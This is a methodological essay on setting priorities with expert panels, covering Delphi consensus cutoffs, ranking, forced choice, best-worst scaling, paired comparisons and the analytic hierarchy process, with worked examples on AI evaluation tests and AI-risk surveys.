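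*Delphi studies in social and health sciences* presents a reporting standard based on a panel's agreement. Under this standard, researchers should state how they defined consensus, how they designed the feedback and, where relevant, how they handled dissent. Written comments are the obvious place to look for the reasons behind dissent, but Schifano and Niederberger note that researchers often don't analyse them systematically.

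### Changing the cutoff after seeing the results

Raising the threshold after too many items pass is a problem because the organisers can by then see which items each possible threshold would remove. In the eight-test example, a threshold of "at least 80%" keeps all eight tests. Changing it to "more than 80%" removes F, G and H, the tests for privacy leaks, discriminatory output and harmful advice to people in distress. A threshold of 100% leaves only A and B, the tests on biological weapons and cyberattacks.

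Other teams have used similar cutoffs, so any of these would look respectable in a report. An organiser who thinks evaluations should focus on catastrophic risks could pick the cutoff that produces that focus, perhaps without noticing the bias. The checklist would then present the organiser's preference as the panel's consensus.

*An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* cites Grant and colleagues' argument that researchers can change a study's conclusions dramatically by choosing a different measure of consensus. They propose registering the analysis plan in advance to prevent this. Webbe and colleagues cite evidence that some teams change their criteria during a study.

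Organisers can still plan for a list that turns out too long. The stillbirth study's protocol allowed for a tighter threshold in that case. It is safer to specify the exact rule in advance, such as "If more than ten items reach 70%, keep the ten with the highest mean ratings, and list the others with their scores." A team that has no such rule but must change the threshold can have someone choose the new one from the scores alone, with the item names hidden. It should then publish the lists from both thresholds so readers can see which items the change removed.

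## Asking experts to rank items or choose a few

If the ratings are bunched, a cutoff fixed in advance may shorten the list almost at random. The alternative is to have experts rank the items or choose only a few, such as three, so that favouring one item means giving up another. Survey researchers call this a forced choice.

### Three forms of the question

In a **full ranking**, each expert puts every item in order, with 1 for the most important. The organisers add up each item's ranks, and the item with the lowest sum comes first. Some use Borda scores instead. On a list of eight, an expert's first choice gets seven points, the second gets six, and the last gets none. Both methods always produce the same order, because moving up one rank lowers an item's rank sum by one and raises its Borda score by one.

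**Ranking within groups.** The organisers sort the items into themes, and each expert ranks the items in each theme separately. Short lists are easier to rank, but the results don't show how items in different themes compare, and an item ranked first in one theme may matter less than an item ranked last in another.

**Choosing a fixed number.** Each expert picks, say, three items without ordering them, and the organisers count how many experts chose each item.

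A full ranking of eight tests settles all 28 pairwise comparisons between them. Choosing three settles 15, since each chosen test is placed above each of the five left out. Splitting the tests into two groups of four and ranking each group separately settles 12. More comparisons give more information if the experts make them carefully, but they may not do so on a long list. When Saeri and colleagues piloted their study of 24 AI risks, experts found it artificial to rank beyond the top few.

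The counting method can change which item comes out ahead. Suppose all ten experts rank one test fourth out of eight, while three rank another test first and seven rank it last. The test that everyone ranked fourth gets 40 Borda points and the other gets 21. If each expert had instead chosen their top three tests, the one ranked fourth would have received no votes and the other would have received three. Counting choices favours items with a few strong supporters, while Borda scores favour items that everyone finds fairly important.

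A published "ranked list" may be based on ratings, with no expert having ranked the items. *Ideometrics*, an overview of methods for prioritising ideas, describes Delphi studies that produce their final ranking by sorting items by mean or median rating. If experts give nearly every item the top rating, a ranking made this way barely separates the items.

### The eight tests again

Suppose the ten experts in the invented example, who rated all eight tests highly, now choose three tests each.

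| Test | Cost in staff-days | Experts rating it critical | Experts choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Biological-weapons assistance | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| B. Cyberattack capability | 30 | 10 | 7 |
| D. Deception | 25 | 9 | 5 |
| C. Operating without supervision | 30 | 9 | 3 |
| E. Resistance to jailbreaks | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| H. Harmful advice to people in distress | 25 | 8 | 2 |
| F. Privacy leaks | 15 | 8 | 1 |
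| G. Discriminatory output | 15 | 8 | 1 |

C, D and E had tied for third place on critical ratings, but D is now ahead. Tests A, B and D take 95 of the 100 staff-days, so the team can plan to run those three. The experts haven't changed their minds about whether the other tests are critical, but they have now said which tests they would prioritize, which the rating scale didn't measure.

D's lead is small, though. If one expert had chosen C instead of D, the two would have tied at four. The team can be fairly confident about A and B, but it should treat third place as uncertain and perhaps ask the panel to compare C, D and E directly.

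The number of choices each expert gets also affects the result. If ten experts choose three of the eight tests each, a test gets 3.75 votes on average. With six choices each, the average would be 7.5 out of ten, and the counts would bunch near the top again. With one choice each, a test that everyone placed second would get no votes. A sensible number of choices is close to the number of tests the team has the capacity to run, which here is three to five.

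### A trial of rating against ranking

The Quebec study of heart care, in which panellists named the 41 items themselves, also included a randomised trial. In *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, Del Grande and Kaczorowski (2023) assigned half of the 36 patients and clinicians to rate the items and half to rank them. They believed this was the first experiment to compare the two methods within a Delphi study.

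In the second round, both groups saw the items in nine themed lists of three to seven. One group rated each item from 1 to 7, and the other ranked the items within each list. The rating group kept items that at least two-thirds of its members had rated 6 or 7, and the ranking group kept items that at least two-thirds had placed in the top half of their list. Both groups happened to keep 16 items. In the third round, the raters rated their 16 again, while the rankers picked their top eight and then ranked those eight and the remaining eight separately.

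Both groups placed the same six items at the top but differed from the seventh onwards. The raters' seventh item was collaboration with pharmacists, and the rankers' was practical help with changing habits. Neither item was on the other group's final list.

The two groups' 16-item lists had 11 items in common. Krippendorff's alpha for how the groups ordered those 11 was 0.811, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers customarily ask for at least 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.669 to 0.920. The calculation also left out the ten items that only one group had kept, so it overstates how similar the two lists were.

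Even the shared top six would have been little help to a clinic that could act on only three items, because the two groups' top threes had only listening to patients in common. The raters' other two items were up-to-date training for staff and a single medical record. The rankers' other two were personalised information about one's own heart health and seeing the same professionals each time. With 17 raters and 13 rankers left by then, chance could account for much of this difference, and the trial can't show which top three was better.

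Some of the difference between the raters' and rankers' results probably came from the themed lists. A rater could give every item in a weak theme a low score, but a ranker had to put one of them at the top. For example, the raters had already dropped two items about adding a weight management specialist and a nutrition specialist to the clinical team, but both reached the rankers' final list, where they finished near the bottom.

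The ratings showed a ceiling effect but the rankings did not, because each ranker could put only eight of the 16 items in the top half.

Ranking had costs:

| | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Median ease of the task (1 = very difficult, 7 = very easy) | 6 | 4 |
| Mean time for the third round | 12 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Panellists who dropped out | 1 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Panellists who gave written reasons in the second round | 14 of 18 (78%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

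The difference in difficulty is clear. The difference in time narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference in dropouts could easily be chance. Three of the six people who dropped out left before seeing a rating or ranking question. The drop in written reasons is more worrying, because panellists learn from one another through those comments and organisers use them to find out why an item matters.

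Del Grande and Kaczorowski conclude that organisers may prefer rating unless they want to avoid a ceiling effect. That is reasonable general advice, but most of the AI checklists described so far fall under the exception. A team whose panel is likely to call everything critical has good reason to accept a harder questionnaire. Some of the difficulty is unavoidable because panellists must choose between items they value, a choice the evaluation team would otherwise have to make without them.

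Organisers can reduce the drawbacks of ranking by asking for ratings and comments first. *Care priorities for stroke patients developing cognitive difficulties* describes a panel that did this. In the first round, professionals rated their approval of ten care options in each of five clinical scenarios. Approval for each option was much the same across the scenarios, so the team then asked the panel to rank the ten options in each scenario. Del Grande and Kaczorowski cite advice to cut longer lists to 20 items or fewer before ranking. But if organisers use bunched ratings to make that cut, they may lose items that the experts would have ranked near the top.

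### What a much larger survey found

The 1980 survey in which a tenth of American adults gave all 13 qualities of a child the same rating also tested a forced choice. *The Measurement of Values for Children* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1983) compared parents' answers under the two methods. The survey randomly assigned 318 parents to rate each quality on a five-point scale. The other 655 picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those three, then the three least important and the least important of all. These four questions sort 13 items into five levels without a full ranking, which could suit a busy panel.

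The average order of the qualities was almost the same either way, with a correlation of 0.966. But the choices separated the less valued qualities far better:

| Quality | Chosen among the top three | Rated extremely important |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Good sense and sound judgement | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| Good manners | 24.5% | 29.6% |
| Interest in how and why things happen | 16.9% | 27.0% |
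| Being neat and clean | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Acting as a boy or girl should | 3.4% | 24.8% |

Seven of the 13 qualities, including the last four in the table, had ratings within six percentage points of one another, but the share of parents who chose each of them ranged from 3.4% to 24.5%. An organiser looking for items to drop would have learned much more from the choices than from the ratings.

The two methods also differed in how parents' values were related. When parents chose, those who valued obedience and good manners more tended to value curiosity and good judgement less. Parents who rated tended to value both sets or neither, which Alwin and Krosnick attribute to the parents who rated everything highly. Education, occupation, income, race and religion together accounted for 44% of the variation in this trade-off when parents chose, and 27% when they rated.

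Part of the opposition between the two sets of values comes from the ranking method. Each person's ranks add up to the same total, so putting one quality higher pushes others lower even if the person sees no conflict between them. The better prediction from background is harder to attribute to the method, but researchers have not settled which method is better. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) reported evidence that ratings are more valid. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985), the published version of Alwin and Krosnick's own comparison, drew the narrower conclusion that the methods agree on the average order but differ in the underlying structure.

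The agreement on average order is less reassuring for an expert panel. Among hundreds of respondents, the minority who use the whole scale can be enough to put the averages in order, but a panel of ten may include nobody who does. The survey also covered qualities that the public valued to very different degrees, whereas organisers usually choose the items on an AI checklist because each one seems important.

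### The 272 experts and their top concerns

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to judge risks one at a time and also to choose a few. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

The severity estimates covered the next five years, and the worst of the five levels, catastrophic harm, meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming current practices continue, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These five had the highest mean severity:

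| Risk | Mean severity (of 5) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05 points, so a regulator can't use the means to decide which of the five to address first. The chances of catastrophe vary more, but their uncertainty ranges overlap too. Practical safeguards lowered the expected severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe. Three are in this table (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power), and the other two are environmental harm and inequality combined with unemployment.

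The panel was clearer about who is exposed and who should act. It judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and information, finance and national security the most exposed economic sectors. It gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

Saeri and colleagues warn that these are the beliefs of risk specialists, who tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. And 18 risks with a 10% chance each don't make at least one catastrophe nearly certain, because the same events could drive several of the risks.

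The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most over the same five years. The team preferred this to ranking all 24 risks partly because it resembles the decision governments face when they can act on only a few. Experts chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8%), followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each).

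Nearly three-quarters of the panel therefore left out the leading risk. If everyone had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of the panel would have chosen each one, so the choices weren't random. But they were widely scattered, and the five-point gap between first and fifth place could be due to chance.

The study can't establish that experts disagreed in ways that showed in their choices but not in their severity estimates, because the respondents and the question both changed. Experts estimated severity only for risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one, whereas everyone could choose their top concerns from all 24 risks. A severity estimate describes how much harm a risk might do in a defined scenario. Concern can also depend on how likely anyone is to deal with the risk, or on what has been in the news. Overreliance on AI was eighth among the top concerns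 but 20th in severity, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have reacted to prominent risks outside their expertise. A clean comparison would require asking the same experts both questions about the same risks.

Overlapping categories may also have split the experts' choices. The team acknowledges that "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" overlap, and an expert worried about AI-designed pathogens could reasonably have picked either. Between 26.8% and 48.4% of the panel chose at least one of the two, depending on how many experts chose both, so a single combined category might have been chosen by close to half the panel.

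Even so, no risk in this list came near a majority, which a rating scale can easily hide. The AI ethics panel in the study by Stahl and colleagues was similarly divided when its members chose up to three remedies. Organisers who get such a result should report that the panel has no shared priority. Calling the item with 26.8% "the experts' top priority" would match the count but wrongly suggest that the panel agreed.

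### Choosing ten measures out of 27

Making experts choose a few items can also show which ones they really favour. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts. The results reflect opinion in August 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were prominent models. The experts rated whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats such as chemical and biological weapons, and discrimination. They then picked the combination of ten measures they thought would work best.

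The ratings were generous. For disruption of critical sectors, more than half of the experts thought that most of the measures would work, and at least 91% considered each measure technically feasible. Uuk and colleagues singled out three measures that did well on both questions:

| Measure | Agreed it would be effective, across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% to 91% |
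| Risk assessment before deployment | 70% to 86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62% to 87% |

More than 40% of the experts included each of these in their ten, and almost two-thirds included third-party audits, the clear favourite. The 40% threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because anyone choosing ten of 27 measures picks 37% of the list, so a measure of average popularity nearly reaches it. Two more measures, protection for whistleblowers and outside assessment of a company's testing procedures, also had over 60% agreement for all four risks, and over 40% of the experts chose them. The researchers' decision to highlight three measures instead of five was partly a judgement.

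A ban on high-stakes uses ranked higher in the combinations than in the ratings, and two kinds of access for outside researchers ranked lower. This may be because the experts were choosing a set. Someone who wants researchers to have access may pick one of the two measures and see little need for the other. Uuk and colleagues caution that the shifts may just reflect inconsistent answers to a long survey, which 29 people started but didn't finish.

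The instructions also removed much of what makes real choices hard by telling the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The experts did not have to weigh the cost, and only 7.9% of the respondents worked in industry.

### What ranks and choices leave out

A ranking shows the order of items but not how far apart they are in importance. One expert may think the biological-weapons test is vital and the other seven tests barely matter, while another thinks all eight are almost equally important, yet both can give the same ranking. Del Grande and colleagues warn that this can lead organisers to draw a cutoff in the wrong place, since the items just above and below the line may be nearly equal or far apart. Ratings contain some of this information, which is one reason to collect both ratings and rankings.

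A strict ranking makes experts put one test above another even when they see no difference between them. If many experts guess, the guesses partly cancel out, but on a small panel they can decide a close result. Organisers can allow tied ranks or let experts mark a choice as arbitrary. Kendall's W also helps, because a low value is a reason not to trust the order.

Experts who rank eight tests all assign the same ranks, from 1 to 8, however important they think the tests are overall. A panel that considers all eight essential could therefore return the same ranking as a panel that considers none of them worth running. The organisers have to ask separately how much testing the experts want. For instance, each expert could mark the point in their ranking below which they would release the model without running the tests.

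Splitting an item gives its subject more places on a list that experts rate, but when experts choose only a few items, it can lower the subject's ranking by dividing its support. In the example, seven experts chose the cyberattack test and five chose deception testing. If the drafter had split the cyberattack test into three items, those seven experts might have divided their support three, two and two, and all three items would have ranked below deception testing.

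Adding or removing a minor item can even reverse the order of two others. Suppose five experts rank tests A, B and C, with two points for first place and one for second. Three experts rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. B wins with seven points, A has six and C has two. If the organisers then drop C because it came last, A beats B by three experts to two, although nobody has changed their mind.

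Organisers who have full rankings can check whether low-placed items affect the top of the list by removing each one in turn and recalculating the totals. If the top of the list changes, they should report the top items that changed places as too close to separate. They can't run the same check on a choose-three question, because they don't know which item each expert would have picked fourth.

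## Best-worst scaling and paired comparisons

In best-worst scaling, the list is split into small sets, usually of four or five items, and the expert picks the most and least important item in each set. This is easier than ranking a long list in full, and unlike a choose-three question, it shows where the experts would put the remaining items. Researchers developed the method in the late 1980s, and *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* describes three versions of it. In the version that suits a checklist, often called "case 1", experts compare whole items with one another.

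If an expert picks A as the most important of four items and D as the least, then A ranks above B, C and D, and both B and C rank above D. Those two picks determine the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

### Building the sets

Every item should appear equally often, and every pair of items should appear together equally often, so that no item faces weaker competition than the rest. Statisticians call such a plan a balanced incomplete block design. Fernholz, Ermakova and colleagues (2024), in *User-driven prioritization of ethical principles for artificial intelligence systems*, give the conditions it must meet. For v items in b sets of k items each, with each item in r sets and each pair together in λ sets:

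vr = bk, r(k − 1) = λ(v − 1), and b ≥ v

The invented example of eight tests fits into 14 sets of four, with each test in seven sets and each pair together in three. The first condition gives 8 × 7 = 14 × 4 = 56, and the second gives 7 × 3 = 3 × 7 = 21. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that a design exists, but one does here:

| First set | Second set |
|---|---|
| A B C D | E F G H |
| A B E F | C D G H |
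| A C E G | B D F H |
| A B G H | C D E F |
| A C F H | B D E G |
| A D E H | B C F G |
| A D F G | B C E H |

Each row contains all eight tests once. The organisers should shuffle the sets, and the tests within each set, for every expert.

An item's score is the number of times experts picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. Scores run from −1 to 1. With ten experts, each test appears 70 times. If they pick the biological-weapons test as best 42 times and as worst 4 times, it scores (42 − 4)/70 = 0.54. The full results might look like this:

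| Test | Picked best | Picked worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Biological-weapons assistance | 42 | 4 | 0.54 |
| B. Cyberattack capability | 34 | 5 | 0.41 |
| D. Deception | 22 | 10 | 0.17 |
| C. Operating without supervision | 16 | 13 | 0.04 |
| E. Resistance to jailbreaks | 11 | 18 | −0.10 |
| H. Harmful advice to people in distress | 8 | 25 | −0.24 |
| F. Privacy leaks | 4 | 31 | −0.39 |
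| G. Discriminatory output | 3 | 34 | −0.44 |

C and E tied when each expert chose three tests, but C is now ahead. The panel has also ranked the tests at the bottom of the list, which helps a team decide what to drop.

The method is weakest at ordering tests in the middle of the list. Suppose one expert would rank the tests strictly from A to H and answers without error. D and E appear together in three of her sets, but each of those sets also contains a test she considers more important than both and one she considers less important. Her answers therefore never show that she prefers D to E. E even scores higher than D (0.14 against −0.14), because E is the best test in the set E F G H and D is the worst in A B C D. Organisers can balance this out across the panel by assigning the letters to tests differently for each expert.

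### From picks to a scale with distances

Analysts can also fit a choice model, which gives every item i an unknown importance value uᵢ. The model assumes that experts tend to pick the best-worst pair with the largest difference in importance. The chance that an expert picks i as best and j as worst is

P(i best, j worst) = exp(uᵢ − uⱼ) / Σ exp(uₖ − uₗ)

where the sum covers every possible best-worst answer for that set. A set of four has 12 possible answers.

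Suppose the strengths of A, B, C and D, or exp(u), are 4, 2, 1 and 1. The answer "A best, C worst" has a weight of 4 ÷ 1 = 4. The weights of all 12 possible answers add up to 18, so an expert gives this answer with probability 4/18, or 22%. In practice, software estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the panel's actual picks most likely. Analysts often rescale the results to add up to 100, as *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) describes for market research. In this example, the rescaled strengths are 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5.

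The basic model assumes that all experts share the same values and that each answer is independent. Both assumptions are doubtful for a small mixed panel. If half the experts put biological weapons first and half put discrimination first, one shared scale describes neither half. Ten experts answering 14 sets each also provide less information than 140 people answering one set each. Analysts can use more elaborate models to estimate separate values for each expert, but with little data per person, those estimates depend heavily on the group average.

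On this scale, experts are twice as likely to choose an item with 50 points over one with 25 as the other way round. This doesn't mean the first item would prevent twice as much harm or deserves twice the staff time. The distances between items depend on how consistently experts choose one over another. If all ten experts picked A every time it appeared, its estimated strength would grow without limit, even if each of them thought it only slightly more important than B. For a panel of ten, the simple score is usually safer to publish.

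### Evidence on reliability and separation

The most direct comparison with a rating scale comes from research on language. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had online workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Twenty workers rated each term on a nine-point scale. Others picked the most positive and most negative term in sets of four. Each term appeared in eight sets, and ten workers judged each set. Each method produced about 64,000 answers.

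The researchers then randomly split each method's answers into two halves, ranked the terms using each half, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Nine-point ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 444 phrases with a negative word such as "not" | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 83 of those phrases with a positive meaning, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

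The difference is small overall but very large for the last group. The phrases in that group all have broadly similar meanings, just as items on a checklist can all be similarly important, and rating them hardly produced a repeatable order. The full set of terms ranged from very negative to very positive, so the overall figures are less relevant to a list on which everything is critical.

Best-worst scaling also matched the 0.95 reliability of the ratings with 30% as many answers. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted choosing the best and worst of four items as one answer, the same as a single rating, and did not measure the effort each took. If a set of four takes three times as long as a rating, best-worst scaling would take about 90% as long as the ratings overall.

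*Measuring the intensity of emotions* covers studies in which people compared emotions in pairs and judged the size of each difference. It reports that these comparisons could distinguish emotions about half a point apart on a scale from 0 to 10, while direct ratings needed a gap of about one point. Average reliability was 0.95 for the comparisons and 0.79 for the ratings. These figures are not fully comparable, because the one for ratings came from repeated ratings, while the one for comparisons sometimes came from resampling a single session.

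Best-worst scaling may also give steadier results than ranking. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, asked people to order ten life values, such as security and tradition, twice within minutes. One group of 101 ranked all ten, and another group of 100 picked the most and least important from each of 11 sets of five or six. The average agreement between a person's two orders was 0.47 for ranking and 0.69 for best-worst scaling, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

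People changed their minds most about the middle of their rankings. The value in sixth place changed for 81% of people, compared with 54% for first place. Best-worst scaling avoided some of these changes by allowing ties. The ten values received only about seven different scores per person, because some were never picked as best or worst in any set. The method also required 22 picks, so part of its advantage may come from collecting more answers.

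The two methods produced almost the same average order, with identical top fives. Rewording the items affected the results more than changing the method did. When the second survey replaced a label such as "benevolence" with "helpful, honest, forgiving", or the reverse, agreement under best-worst scaling fell from 0.82 to 0.41. A panel of AI experts who understand "deception test" differently would probably have the same problem.

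### Paired comparisons

A simpler question shows the expert two items and asks which is more important. The usual way to turn the answers into a scale is the Bradley-Terry model, which also ranks chess players. It gives each item a strength γ, and the chance that item i beats item j is

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

If the cyberattack test has a strength of 2 and the deception test has a strength of 1, an expert should prefer the cyberattack test two times out of three. As with best-worst scaling, software finds the strengths that best fit all the answers, and only their ratios matter.

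AI researchers already use the model to compare systems. *Long-Span Question-Answering* (2024), for instance, ranks systems by having a language model judge pairs of their answers. The statistical model assumes that comparisons are independent, as *Speech-Based Prioritization for Schizophrenia Intervention* (2025) notes when using it to rank patients by severity. It also gives each item a single strength, so it can't represent a panel that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It would score the three items as equally strong.

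Experts who can't choose between two grave risks may want to call a tie. One simple solution is to count each tie as one win for each side, as *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) does.

Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 questions for n items, so the number grows roughly with the square of the list's length:

| Items | All pairs | Best-worst sets, at two per item |
|---|---|---|
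| 8 | 28 | 16 |
| 24 | 276 | 48 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 100 |

*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* describes designs that use even fewer sets, such as 50 sets to score 50 items. Organisers can also skip some pairs, or divide the pairs or sets among the panel. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that reliability depended on the total number of answers, not on whether they came from more sets or more people per set. For 24 AI risks, each of ten experts could answer 12 of the 48 sets, and each risk would still appear about 20 times. But no expert would answer enough sets to give a full ranking of their own, so disagreements would be harder to find.

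Comparing every pair of eight tests takes 28 questions with one pick each, the same number of picks as 14 best-worst sets with two picks each. Each paired question is easier to answer than a best-worst set, and it always shows which of the two tests the expert puts first, even when both are in the middle of the list. Paired questions are a good choice when an earlier round has left a few tests too close to separate.

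### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process in the 1970s. Experts also compare items in pairs, but they judge how many times more important one item is than the other. On Saaty's scale, 1 means equal importance, 3 means moderately more important, and 9 means extremely more important. If A gets a 3 against B, B automatically gets 1/3 against A.

Suppose an expert compares the tests for biological weapons (A), cyberattacks (B) and privacy leaks (F):

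| | A | B | F | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.65 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| F | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.12 |

One way to find the weights is to multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root (because there are three items), and divide each root by the sum of the roots. The roots are 2.47, 0.87 and 0.46, which give the weights in the last column. Saaty's method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector and gives the same weights for three items, but can give slightly different ones for longer lists.

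These answers aren't perfectly consistent. If A is three times as important as B, and B is twice as important as F, then A should be six times as important as F, but the expert said five. The consistency index measures this mismatch as (λ − n)/(n − 1), where n is the number of items and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent. Dividing the index by its average value for random answers, about 0.58 for three items, gives the consistency ratio. Analysts usually accept a ratio below 0.1, and this expert's ratio is about 0.003. If she had called F twice as important as A, she would have ranked A above B, B above F, and F above A, and the ratio would have been about 0.63.

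Passing this check shows only that an expert's answers are consistent with one another. Ten experts could all pass it and still disagree completely. The scale's conversion of words into numbers is also questionable, because an expert who calls one test "moderately" more important may not mean that it deserves three times the weight.

The process handles long lists by grouping items under headings. Experts compare the main headings, then the items under each one, and the analyst multiplies each item's weight by its heading's weight. Grouping saves many comparisons, but how the organisers group the items can affect the weights, just as splitting an item can.

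A long-standing criticism is that adding an item can reverse the order of two others. Suppose a team scores tests on the severity and likelihood of the harm, giving both criteria equal weight. The privacy test scores 1 for severity and 4 for likelihood, and the biological-weapons test scores 3 and 1. The process divides the scores under each criterion by their total and averages the resulting shares. The team then adds a discrimination test with the same scores as the privacy test:

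| Test | Weight with two tests | Weight with three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy leaks | 0.525 | 0.322 |
| Biological weapons | 0.475 | 0.356 |
| Discriminatory output | | 0.322 |

The biological-weapons test moves from second place to first, although neither its scores nor the privacy test's have changed. The new test takes a larger share of the likelihood points than of the severity points, and the privacy test's advantage was in likelihood. Dividing by the highest score under each criterion instead of the total prevents this reversal, but a new item with the highest score could still cause one. Some defenders of the process argue that adding a similar alternative should sometimes change the order, because it makes the first one less distinctive. That may be reasonable when choosing between products, but it's hard to see why adding a discrimination test to the list should make a privacy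 test less urgent.

### Precise weights for judging health chatbots

Liao, Li and colleagues combined a Delphi study with the analytic hierarchy process in *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Sixteen Chinese experts in the first round and 15 in the second rated the proposed indicators on five-point scales for importance, feasibility and sensitivity (how strongly an indicator affects the assessment result).

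All 44 initial indicators reached the cutoff, a mean of 3.5, on all three scales. The team removed seven after discussion, mostly because they overlapped with others or would be hard to assess. The experts then compared the remaining indicators in pairs. The final index has 28 detailed indicators under three main headings:

| Heading | Mean importance rating (of 5) | Weight from paired judgements |
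|---|---|---|
| Ethics and compliance | 4.93 | 0.4781 |
| Health consultation capability | 4.87 | 0.4112 |
| User experience | 4.67 | 0.1107 |

The ratings are bunched near the top and barely distinguish the items, but the first weight from the paired judgements is more than four times the third.

Agreement between the experts' ratings was weak, with Kendall's W ranging from 0.13 to 0.20 across the two rounds and three scales. All the values were statistically significant, which Liao and colleagues took as a sign of strong agreement, but significance means only that the agreement was unlikely to be due to chance. With 15 experts, a W of 0.13 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.07 between two experts' rank orders, so one expert's order would barely help you predict another's.

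The low W doesn't prove the weights are wrong, because it describes the ratings and the weights come from the later paired judgements. Bunched ratings can also produce a low W when experts don't strongly disagree. But the paper reports neither a measure of agreement on the paired judgements nor an uncertainty range for the weights. It gives consistency ratios below 0.1, but software had automatically adjusted them, so they don't show how consistent the experts' original answers were.

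The four decimal places show how precisely the weights were calculated, not how closely another panel would reproduce them. A cautious reader could conclude that these experts gave user experience much less weight than the other two headings. But the gap between those two, 0.4781 and 0.4112, is too small to show which comes first unless we know how much the experts' judgements varied.

The weights also imply trade-offs that the experts may never have considered. If an evaluator uses them to average scores for the three headings, a chatbot can make up for losing one point on ethics and compliance by gaining about 4.3 points on user experience. Overlapping indicators add to the uncertainty. For example, "hallucination" and "generation of factually incorrect information" have a combined weight of 0.1586, more than the highest-weighted single indicator, accurate treatment recommendations (0.1216).

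### Uses on AI risks and principles

Best-worst scaling has rarely been used to study AI priorities, and the clearest examples surveyed the public rather than specialists. Fernholz and colleagues described their survey as the first to apply it to ethical principles for AI. They showed people in Germany 11 sets of five principles, drawn from a list of 11. Each person was randomly assigned to one of four settings: recruitment, predictive policing, self-driving vehicles or hospital robots. They chose the method partly because people might otherwise rate every principle as most important.

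Vo, Woode and Chen, in *Test-Retest Reliability of Case 1 Best-Worst Scaling*, surveyed the Australian public twice, six months apart, about 20 aspects of AI in health care. Harm avoidance, accuracy and privacy ranked highest both times, while industry self-regulation and promoting innovation were among the least important. The researchers report good reliability over time. But they analysed only the 316 people who said their attitudes to AI had not changed, which probably made the answers look more stable.

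The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) came closer to setting priorities for AI tests. It describes a survey of 1,000 Americans that used paired comparisons to find risks that developers should build evaluations for. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. Participants chose one statement from each pair of statements about making AI safe, and could add their own. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants, and each received a score based on its wins and losses.

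The top five statements all came from participants, which is a good argument for letting a panel add items. The top-ranked statement was about people understanding AI and not relying too heavily on what they don't understand, and the project recommended building evaluations for overreliance. But it scored only 67, compared with 63 for the fifth-ranked statement. Another of the top five, that AI should be "used to help (not hurt) people", is hard to vote against and gives an evaluator little idea of what to test.

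None of these projects asked AI safety specialists to choose between specific tests. The 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues estimated severity and chose their top concerns, but made no paired or best-worst comparisons. The case for using best-worst scaling on an AI evaluation checklist therefore rests mainly on evidence from other fields.

### What the method costs

Best-worst scaling takes longer than a rating or ranking question. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the best-worst version took 8.6 minutes on average and the ranking version 4.6. For eight AI tests, an expert makes 28 picks instead of eight ratings and has to consider four detailed descriptions in each set. In the German survey, 457 people started and 225 finished, though we can't tell from the study how many left because of the method. Expert time is already scarce. Of the 826 experts whose invitations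 Saeri and colleagues could track, only 163 completed their survey.

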